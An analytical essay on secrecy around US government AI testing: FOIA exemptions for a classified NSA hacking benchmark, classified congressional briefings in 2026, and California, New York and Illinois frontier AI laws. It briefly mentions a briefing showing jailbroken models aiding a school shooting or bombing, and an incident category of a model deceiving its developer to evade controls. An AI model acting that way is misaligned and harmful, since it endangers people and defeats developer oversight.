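A judge could read the seven-page framework quickly. A hacking benchmark would be much harder to review, because the judge would have to decide whether particular tasks could help an attacker after hearing mainly from the agency that wants them secret. Courts can bring in help, as a judge did in the 1980s by appointing a security-cleared lawyer to work through some 14,000 pages about the failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. For an AI benchmark, the judge would need someone who also understood software.

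### Scores and the threshold

If a journalist asks for the NSA's score for a named model and an authorised official has classified that score, the NSA will rely on Exemption 1 and will probably win. Another 2025 D.C. Circuit decision confirms that an agency can withhold properly classified information that meets the standards of the Obama order. Most judges would accept a declaration that the score could guide foreign spies to an unreleased model. Even after the model's release, the NSA might win by arguing that the score revealed something about its methods.

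The other exemptions fit an NSA score badly. Exemption 4 covers commercial information that the government obtained from someone else, but the NSA produced the score itself. Exemption 5's protection for internal deliberation covers advice and opinions that come before a decision, whereas a score is mostly factual. Officials could reply that the score is inseparable from a recommendation on whether to designate the model.

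For CAISI's unclassified results, Exemption 4 is the more likely obstacle. A 2019 Supreme Court ruling on grocery stores' food stamp sales made the exemption easier to use. Information now counts as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, at least when the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Much of what a developer tells CAISI about its safeguards would qualify, but not results the company has already advertised. A judge would still have to decide how far the exemption covers CAISI's own measurements.

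The threshold is the easiest item to defend withholding under Exemption 1. A presidential order classifies the benchmarking process that produces it, and an official can explain why developers or adversaries should not know the threshold. If it were unclassified, the government would struggle to withhold it under Exemption 5, because a standard that officials apply to companies is in effect a rule, and courts have long been hostile to what they call secret law.

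Officials can weaken the legal case for withholding information by discussing it publicly. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of much of a memorandum on the legality of killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in a drone strike, mainly because the government had already made the legal reasoning public. An official who openly cites a classified score to justify urgent action takes a similar risk, although courts normally require the earlier disclosure to be official and to match the withheld information closely. Leaks from unnamed officials don't count. Officials therefore have an incentive to make alarming claims vaguely or anonymously, which makes the claims harder for outsiders to check.

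### The framework's text

The government's basis for withholding the framework under Exemption 5 is easier to challenge. The letter cites the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

The deliberation privilege protects discussion before a decision so that officials can argue frankly. OSTP (2021) withheld records about an earlier AI commission because they concerned "non-final agency actions" and contained recommendations on what to do. By that reasoning, the privilege should not cover a finished framework. The government could cite Forlini, who described the text on 4 August as a "current draft", but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day's meetings with companies as going over a "recently completed framework".

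The government has also shown the text to outsiders. Exemption 5 covers memoranda within and between agencies, and in 2001 the Supreme Court declined to extend it to papers that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department while competing with others for scarce water. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their own interest in how the government reviews their models.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate FOIA request for the framework. He told Mitchell that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege". He is right that an agency can't use the president's privilege to hide its own business, but the privilege can cover documents agencies send to the president's close advisers. In *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (D.D.C. 2023), a conservative group sought the plans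 agencies had sent to the White House under an executive order on access to voting. Three agencies withheld theirs in full under Exemption 5, and the courts sided with the government.

That case is probably the government's best precedent, but the voting plans were proposals to the president's advisers, while the framework is a set of procedures sent to companies. A 2013 case about an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid may be a closer match. The judge ordered the directive's release after finding that it had circulated widely within the government, and she criticised the idea that a president could govern by secret law.

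Under an amendment Congress passed in 2016, an agency must normally show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, even if a privilege applies. The Freedom of the Press Foundation complains that agencies use the deliberation privilege as a catch-all to withhold embarrassing material. It also points out that the privilege is discretionary, so officials may release documents it covers.

The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each passage, which makes Protect Democracy's case difficult. Protect Democracy could win every argument about Exemption 5 and still not see the framework if the judge accepted a short declaration on national security. In May 2026 the U.S. government (2026) also combined Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 in another case to defend withholding an entire memorandum.

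### The names of the trusted partners

Officials say they derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Customer lists are a standard example of commercial information, so the argument for withholding the list under Exemption 4 has some merit. But approving a partner is a government decision, so the resulting list is more than a copy of a company's list.

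In 2023 the D.C. Circuit was sceptical of a similar claim by the Bureau of Prisons, which wanted to withhold the names of companies connected with its supply of an execution drug. The court held that information does not become commercial merely because publishing it might have commercial consequences. Officials would need to explain what a partner's name reveals about a developer's business, which may be easy before a model's release and harder afterwards.

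For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. A newly discovered flaw in a web browser fits this description well, but it is much less obvious that the law covers the name of a power company or review procedures that officials wrote themselves.

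A judge could order officials to name the partners for models already on general sale and let them withhold the rest. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these exemptions.

### When a secret is evidence in another lawsuit

A FOIA plaintiff sues to obtain a document, but in other lawsuits one side may need a secret document as evidence, and the government can then invoke the state secrets privilege. The head of the department concerned must make the claim after personally considering the matter. If the judge finds a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose information that should stay secret for national security, neither side may use the evidence, however badly one of them needs it. Sometimes the case cannot continue without it, and the judge dismisses the suit.

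The Supreme Court set out these rules in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. Three civilian engineers had died when a B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows wanted the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security, and the Court upheld the claim without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. Some defenders of the decision reply that even mundane details about a bomber could have helped the Soviet Union at the time.

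A developer that sued over a blocked release could face the same rule. If it asked for the NSA's score or the threshold, the government would have a strong claim to the privilege, and the developer might be unable to show that officials had misjudged its model. The claim would be weak for an unclassified framework. The privilege would not protect a customer list merely because it was commercially sensitive, though officials could argue that naming the trusted partners would expose weak points in national infrastructure.

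When the government wants to show its secret evidence only to the judge, the person affected may still have a right to see the unclassified part. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court said Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it before losing its property. If courts applied this ruling to AI, a developer facing a restriction could demand the unclassified reasons for it but not any classified score.

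### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The June suspension of Anthropic's models showed that customers are in a worse position than developers. Legion LegalTech, a customer that could not see the grounds for the restriction, sued the United States on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later. Protect Democracy has since cited Legion's complaint to show that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

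A customer in this position has several problems unrelated to classification. The government restricted Anthropic, so the customer was harmed only indirectly. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. A company that loses access to a chatbot is less sympathetic than those residents. The main export-control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the usual form of judicial review, which leaves mostly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their legal powers.

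Timing can also defeat a challenge, because judges generally dismiss a case once the restriction has been lifted, unless the dispute is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a court to decide. A customer cut off for less than three weeks could reasonably argue that this exception applies, but it would need to show that it was likely to be cut off again.

The customer's most promising claim would be that export-control law doesn't allow officials to switch off an AI model at all. A judge could decide that from the statute alone, without seeing any secret evidence. If the customer won, officials would lose that power, but the public would still not know whether Anthropic's models had been dangerous.

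### How much classified information should be public

Judges defer to officials partly because they assume officials classify carefully. People who have worked with secrets often disagree. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in 1997 that the government classified far too much. The commission counted nearly 400,000 Top Secret decisions in 1995 alone, though that count doesn't measure how many of them were wrong.

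The best-known percentages are impressions:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rodney McDaniel, a former official of Reagan's National Security Council (1991) | Only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets | His experience in office |
| Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission (2004) | About three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified | His reading for the commission |
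| Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official (2004) | About half of classified information was overclassified | An answer to a question at a House hearing |

None of the three drew a random sample of documents and had independent reviewers check them. Kean read material about a single historic failure, and he read it after the attacks, when many of the secrets had lost their value. Still, all three had access to classified material and no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Haave was criticising a system she helped to run.

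Firmer evidence comes from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, where officials from several agencies review refusals to declassify. In its first two decades, the panel released additional information in roughly seven of every ten documents it decided. That is a high rate of reversal by insiders, but it may not hold for classified documents in general, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal and many of the documents are decades old. Suppose agencies hold 1,000 classified documents, requesters appeal over 20, and the panel releases more of 14. We would then know that agencies were keeping too much secret in at least 1.4% of the documents, but we would know almost nothing about the rate among the other 980.

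Estimates like these cannot show whether officials have overclassified AI tests. Nobody has published a review of classified AI scores, and a new list of working attacks is very different from a 30-year-old diplomatic cable. Still, the estimates give a judge some reason to read a document before accepting a declaration about it.

The appeals panel may also be useful for AI tests. Under the Obama order, authorised holders of classified information who believe in good faith that its marking is wrong may challenge the marking and, if the agency refuses to change it, appeal to the panel. A cleared engineer at an AI company who thought a test score was harmless could contest its classification this way without going to court or leaking the score, but she would be challenging officials who can delay her employer's next model.

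## Whether classified briefings let Congress test what it is told

Members of Congress can see classified material without filing a FOIA request or persuading a judge. They can ask for a classified briefing, a closed session in which officials or companies present the material to people allowed to see it. Companies and officials briefed members and staff on the newest AI models several times in 2026. But in most of the sessions on the public record, the people making a claim about a model also supplied all the evidence for it.

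### Who gets into the room

Members of Congress need no security clearance, but House members must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House authorises. The Senate does not require such an oath of all its members, though it can expel a senator for leaking its confidential business. Officials who hold a secret, such as the NSA's score for an AI model, still decide which members need to know it, which documents to bring to a briefing and who will present them.

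The smallest audience for a classified briefing is the "Gang of Eight," made up of the four party leaders in the House and Senate and the senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's intelligence committee. In extraordinary circumstances, the law lets a president limit notice of a covert action to them. Testing a company's model is not a covert action, so that law gives officials no grounds for excluding the rest of the intelligence committees. But past administrations have also limited briefings on other sensitive subjects to the Gang of Eight.

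The two intelligence committees together have fewer than 50 of the 535 members of Congress. Agencies must by statute keep these committees "fully and currently informed," but with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Officials could cite the "due regard" phrase to withhold the details of a test. Committees on the armed services, homeland security and spending see classified material on their own subjects. Most other members see little beyond occasional briefings for a whole chamber, where officials give a prepared presentation and only a few members get to ask a question.

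Members rely on staff to prepare those questions, and few staff can attend. Since 2021, each senator has been allowed to have one personal aide cleared for the most tightly held intelligence. House members have traditionally had at most two cleared aides in their own offices, and those aides have not had access to that material. Neither chamber regularly publishes how many of its staff hold clearances, or how many of those could judge a test of an AI model. Congress closed its scientific advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, when the office had about 140 staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work.

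Senate staff can't easily check claims about commercial models either. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported in September that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate. An aide who heard a claim about one of those tools could not try the tool at work, although any paying customer could.

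### What members can do with what they hear

Members of Congress normally cannot take phones into a secure briefing room or take their notes out. In the most restricted briefings, they may not bring staff or discuss the subject with them afterwards. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on a secret surveillance programme under those conditions. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate what he had heard. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not give it to a typist, and he kept a sealed copy to prove that he had objected.

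A technical adviser matters because an accurate number can still mislead. In a hypothetical briefing, officials tell a senator that a new model broke into eight of ten simulated company networks. A specialist would ask how many attempts the model had. With 20 attempts at each network and an 8% chance of success per attempt, we would expect it to break into about eight of the ten. That could still be dangerous, since real attackers can also try again. But if a company's defenders would notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out, the 8% is the more useful figure. A senator without a specialist beside her may not think to ask about the number of attempts until after the briefing.

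A member of Congress briefed on a classified AI benchmark result cannot describe the test to a university professor who lacks a clearance and a need to know, and the agency that classified the result would normally have a say in both. But committees can bring in cleared outsiders. In the late 1990s the Senate Intelligence Committee set up a Technical Advisory Group of scientists and industry experts, who examined whether the NSA was keeping up with changes in communications technology. A similar group could examine the classified benchmark.

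A member who concludes that officials have exaggerated can say so in Congress without being prosecuted for it. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning members "in any other Place" about what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, at a late-night subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging private publication of the papers.

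A senator could therefore read out an NSA score on the Senate floor without risking prison, but she would not have that protection in a television interview. Her colleagues could still censure her, remove her from a committee or expel her, and officials might tell her less in future. The clause is therefore less useful to a member who wants to keep checking what officials say than to one willing to break the rules once.

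Both chambers can also lawfully publish classified information. Their intelligence committees can vote to release it and, if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. In 2018 Republicans on the House committee voted under this procedure to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, and President Trump allowed its release. He initially blocked the Democrats' reply, then allowed a redacted version about two weeks later. A majority can use the procedure to correct an official claim or to publish only the evidence that supports its own position.

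### The briefings of 2026

In late April OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on their new models to House Homeland Security Committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had held several such sessions with House and Senate committees that week, and one with the White House. The public account mentions no independent expert and gives no reason for classifying the briefings. Officials cannot classify a company's own test results, so the secret parts presumably came from the government. If so, a staff member who heard a government finding that undercut a company's public claim could not mention it.

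At another briefing that week, presenters showed committee members how someone could use jailbroken models to help carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" afterward. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress was "light years behind" and that most of what he had seen was "readily off the shelf". Outsiders could therefore repeat the demonstration, which made it better evidence than most claims about unreleased models.

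In May, Anthropic executives gave members of the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos, the model the company had held back from general release. A committee aide said the demonstration "reinforced the urgency" of letting federal agencies use the most advanced American models to find and patch flaws before criminals or foreign governments exploited them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The aide may well have been right, but the conclusion also suited Anthropic, which stood to gain government customers and was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk. Members did ask about that dispute.

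The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, heard about the Mythos model from General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA. The agency reportedly had access to the model, so the senators got an account from someone who wasn't selling it. Warner gave no further details.

In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, said part of the meetings would cover the models' effect on work. At the time, officials were finishing the review framework that would apply to OpenAI's products.

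Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, chose different speakers. In early September, Axios reported that he would hold a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the announced speakers as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They were independent of the developers but hardly neutral, since Hinton and Tegmark have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe.

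On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked the administration for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted officials to explain how they tested frontier models before release, kept advanced chips from China, and would defend hospitals, power grids and other services from AI-enabled attacks. His statement gave no date and named no officials who would attend, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a staff report by the news site FingerLakes1.com. No public record shows that the briefing took place. An all-senators briefing is hard to hide because reporters can watch the senators walk in, but the missing record does not prove that officials refused.

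| Session in 2026 | Classified? | Independent expert in the room? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, to House Homeland Security staff (April) | Yes | None reported |
| Jailbroken models, shown to House Homeland Security members (April) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| NSA director to Cotton and Warner on Mythos (by mid-May) | Not disclosed | None reported |
| Anthropic's Mythos demonstration to House Homeland Security members (May) | Not disclosed | None reported |
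| Altman to lawmakers (planned for July) | Not disclosed | None reported |
| Sanders's briefing for senators (announced for 16 September) | Private, but not described as classified | Yes, three announced |
| Officials to all senators (requested by Schumer) | Yes, if held | None requested |

No session on the public record clearly combined secret evidence with an independent expert who could question it. Sanders invited the experts, but nothing suggests that they brought classified scores. Some committees may have held such sessions undisclosed, since outsiders are least likely to hear about the most sensitive briefings.

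### What Congress asked for and did not get

On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross asking for a plan to deal with AI-discovered software flaws (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They wanted a way to coordinate reports of flaws, early access to new models for vetted defenders, and a process for spotting sudden jumps in capability. They also asked for "timely congressional briefings" when new capabilities affected national security or critical infrastructure.

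Executive Order 14409, signed less than three weeks later, set up versions of the first three: a clearinghouse for software flaws, a system of trusted partners, and a classified benchmark that covers only hacking. It did not create any duty to brief Congress, so members who had asked for a regular channel still had to rely on letters. The order may have been largely written before their letter arrived, so the omission doesn't prove that officials read the request and rejected it.

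Three of the letters sent that autumn were about different gaps. On 24 September Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal discussions between the National Security Council and both AI developers and cyber experts (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Those talks would inform the executive branch rather than Congress. In early October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the unpublished framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). They were in effect asking about the meetings to which officials had invited companies but not the public.

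Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a bipartisan pair, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Independent tests would give members of Congress something to compare with a briefing, whereas another briefing might only repeat the first.

### Two readings of the same briefings

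Defenders of closed briefings argue that they get facts to the people who must act on them. Company executives and generals can speak more frankly in a secure room, and members can interrupt them. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the sessions helped make sure "Congress is asking the right questions". Some of the 2026 sessions offered a basic check. OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate briefings in April, so staff could notice if they contradicted each other, and Cotton and Warner could compare the NSA's account of Mythos with Anthropic's.

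Critics reply that the presenter supplies both the claim and the evidence. A live demonstration, for example, shows that a model can do something at least once, but not how often it fails, how much help it had, or whether last year's model could do the same. A company that wants to impress legislators will rehearse, and will choose software on which its model does well.

In the letter of 13 May, 35 members asked for a national plan largely on the basis of Anthropic's unchecked account of its own product. They cited the company's statements that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of the flaws the company had found were still unpatched. The members attributed these figures to Anthropic, and the company had a sound reason to withhold the details.

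I don't think the two sides need to disagree about every session. Congress can partly test what it is told in a briefing from two rival companies and an intelligence agency, but it can test very little when one company gives a rehearsed demonstration.

A committee could improve a demonstration without publishing anything. It could choose the software on the day, have the company run an older model on the same task, and ask to see the failed attempts. It could also bring in a specialist from GAO, whose job wouldn't depend on the result.

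### Renewing the law behind GOLD EAGLE

The dispute over GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, shows how secrecy can affect a vote in Congress. The clearinghouse relies on companies to report flaws, but they worry that sharing this information will get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Congress wrote the Act to last ten years. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since kept it in force through short extensions.

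When the White House launched GOLD EAGLE on 14 July 2026, the Act was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official urged Congress to renew it, saying that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to the complaint by Protect Democracy (2026). But the announcement named no participating companies and gave no terms or legal authority for the clearinghouse, and the group alleged that Congress had not seen the rules either. Officials may have shown them to some members privately.

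The terms could matter to a legislator deciding whether to renew, because they might show which companies hear about a flaw first, or whether intelligence agencies may withhold some flaws from the maker to use in their own hacking. The House members who wrote in May had raised a version of the second question when they asked whether the government's process for deciding when to disclose a flaw needed to change to handle the number AI was finding.

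Congress extended the protections anyway, through a stopgap funding bill that moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Members who wanted to keep the government open therefore had little chance to vote on the Act separately, and no sign has emerged that they demanded GOLD EAGLE's terms in return. The government later cited the same Act as a ground for refusing Protect Democracy's FOIA request for records about the programme.

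But the secrecy does not seem to have decided the outcome. A longer renewal has stalled because Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wants to attach an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Most other members seem to have supported the Act on its merits for years. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it to 2035, long before GOLD EAGLE was known. A member could reasonably vote to protect information sharing across the economy without knowing how one clearinghouse worked.

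Outsiders could also test part of the official's warning using public evidence. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. That suggests existing arrangements can survive some uncertainty. He added that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, which would matter more to a clearinghouse launched in July than to established groups. So the official was probably partly right, but "fundamentally challenged" sounds too strong for the short run.

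At the start of November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill included one and the Senate version did not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). In early December the law's protections were days from expiring again. Congress could use the next extension to require a copy of GOLD EAGLE's terms within, say, 30 days, with any classified parts going to the relevant committees.

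### How Congress can demand more than a briefing

Subpoenas are the best-known tool, but they work slowly against a president who resists. A committee can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not prosecute officials for withholding information over which the president has claimed executive privilege. The committee can sue instead, but that can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. AI developers could release five or six generations of models in that time.

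Congress can get information more easily from companies than from executive agencies, because companies cannot claim executive privilege, and neither a trade secret nor a confidentiality agreement excuses them from a congressional subpoena. A committee could demand a developer's full in-house results for a model, including those it left out of its announcement. It would have more trouble getting the model's score on a government test from the company's files. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for FBI letters requesting national security wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The appeals court declined to rule for either side and told the department and the House to negotiate.

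GAO offers a less confrontational way to check a claim. Its auditors work for Congress, can hold clearances and have a legal right to most agency records. The president cannot simply dismiss the head of GAO the way he can dismiss an inspector general. GAO could compare an official's public statements with the classified results, give the committees a full report and publish an unclassified version. However, GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and the administration might try to put the NSA's tests in that category.

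Congress can also hold back money. In the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year, it withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats. A similar clause could withhold part of the money for the SI Force or Cairncross's office until the committees received the review framework. Such a clause works best when it demands a specific document, because officials can satisfy a demand for "information" with a vague slide presentation.

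A single senator can pressure an agency by delaying a nomination. In 2025 Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, held up Trump's nominee to lead CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to force the release of an unclassified 2022 report on weaknesses in the phone network. That July the agency said it would publish the report. The tactic suits unclassified material that is being withheld, because officials cannot cite damage to national security as a reason to keep it secret.

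Congress can order classified findings to be declassified by passing a statute. In 2023, with no votes against, both chambers passed a law requiring the director of national intelligence to declassify information on possible links between a laboratory in Wuhan and the origin of Covid-19. The director's short report, published that June, described the agencies' disagreements but disappointed members who wanted the underlying intelligence. A law on AI tests would need to specify exactly what officials must publish, such as the number of tasks, the success rate and the results for earlier models.

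### What the new majority could change in January 2027

When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, they will also gain the committee chairs and the power to issue most subpoenas. Paul will lose the chair he has used to block a long renewal of the 2015 Act. Roll Call noted that the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, is retiring and that Maggie Hassan, the next most senior, co-sponsored his bill for a ten-year extension. Democrats could pass that bill as it stands, or first ask to see how GOLD EAGLE works.

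John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has asked the party's next Senate leader to go further. In a letter of 19 November to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, he proposed a select committee on AI with the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology, and policies to support outside evaluation of models (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026)). A dedicated committee could hire staff who understand benchmarks and keep them for years. But it might also give officials a reason to brief only that committee and tell everyone else that Congress had been informed.

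Even with a majority, Democrats will have limited power to force disclosure by law. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 they normally need to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto what passes. Their best chance is therefore to attach a disclosure requirement to a spending or defence bill that he wants to sign. They will also have partisan reasons to make his officials look careless, so a Democratic chair's account of a secret briefing would deserve the same scrutiny as the administration's.

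A change of party does not guarantee more openness either. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy have criticised Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors when he was majority leader in 2023 (Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). His nine forums that year included civil rights groups, unions and academics as well as companies, a wider range than at most of the 2026 briefings. But the forums did not involve classified test scores, so there was no need to close them to protect secrets like those surrounding the NSA's benchmark. If Schumer gets the briefing he asked for in September, the senators will have to meet in a secure room, but they could hold a public hearing beforehand where independent specialists suggest what to ask.

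## Whether states can regulate without seeing federal test results

Members of Congress can at least ask for a classified briefing, but state legislators have no standing to do so. California, New York and Illinois have still passed laws on frontier AI. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Silicon Valley, says federal secrecy makes that work harder. He gave his reasons under oath in the *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), which he signed on 30 August to support Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

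Becker's main complaint was that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Legislators had to decide whether a state standard should copy, add to or depart from a federal review framework that none of them was allowed to read. They also faced the threat of preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, without knowing what the federal rules were. Constituents were asking Becker which rules governed the AI industry and whether the federal government could shut down a company's models again, as it had in June, and he could not fully answer them.

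Becker is not a neutral witness, since he had called Trump's moves against state AI laws "reckless attacks" in *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2025). But the declaration takes no position on the merits of federal policy, and anyone can check most of its argument against the text of the state laws.

### What became of SB 813

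Becker's example was SB 813, a California bill on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much the bill changed across successive versions. Under an early version, if a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Consumer advocates objected, and legislators removed the provision. Becker cited this as evidence that a legislature can write voluntary AI standards in public.

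The state senate gave the bill final approval, 37 to 0, on the day Becker signed his declaration, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Protect Democracy filed the declaration two days later, so no judge could have ordered disclosure before the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that the new laws also set up a state registry of AI auditors.

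Secrecy therefore did not stop California from legislating, but it may still affect how the state carries out the law. Becker's declaration described a new AI standards commission, but the final version gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing verification organisations. The agency must align those criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and may consult federal agencies. It can use CAISI's published guidance but not the unpublished framework. The harm is probably modest. Both schemes are voluntary, so a mismatch would be more likely to make companies repeat tests than to put them under contradictory orders.

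Becker could have found a stronger example in SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, in force since January. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, taking into account similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whereas the NSA's threshold is a secret level of hacking ability. A model trained with less computing power could exceed the federal threshold but fall outside the state law, and the department would have no way of knowing.

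### What the states ask companies for

State regulators get most of their information from developers, as state laws require, rather than from the federal government. The strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, these companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house.

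New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, SB 315 is the first state law to require independent safety audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
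| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Under the California and Illinois laws, an alarming test result, such as a model proving able to break into a bank, is generally not a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

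All three laws also let developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The New York clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), is nearly identical to California's. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security permits, and keep the original for five years. Readers should therefore know when something is missing, unlike with tests on the classified benchmark.

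State officials might not see unredacted documents either. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor read the unredacted versions of a company's published documents, but state officials get the audit report with redactions, even if they ask for it. According to PolicyRisk, New York's original RAISE Act would have let state agencies see a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required, but legislators replaced that version before it took effect.

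The California and Illinois laws also keep some information secret, exempting incident reports and summaries of in-house risk from public records requests. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, but SB 53 has no similar provision for the summaries, so Becker might have as much trouble seeing the summaries as he had seeing the federal framework. Legislators will get an annual report that combines the incidents and removes names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

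### If a federal test finds a dangerous capability

Suppose a large California AI developer tests an unreleased model in February and finds that it can break into a simulated power company's network without human help. In March the NSA gets a similar result on its classified tasks and tells an engineer at the developer who has a security clearance. The developer plans to release the model in June.

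The company is not allowed to give California the NSA's result, because the result is classified and no state law can override that. SB 53 doesn't appear to require the company to disclose it anyway. The finding is not an incident, and the NSA's test is not part of the company's own risk assessment unless the company's safety framework includes it.

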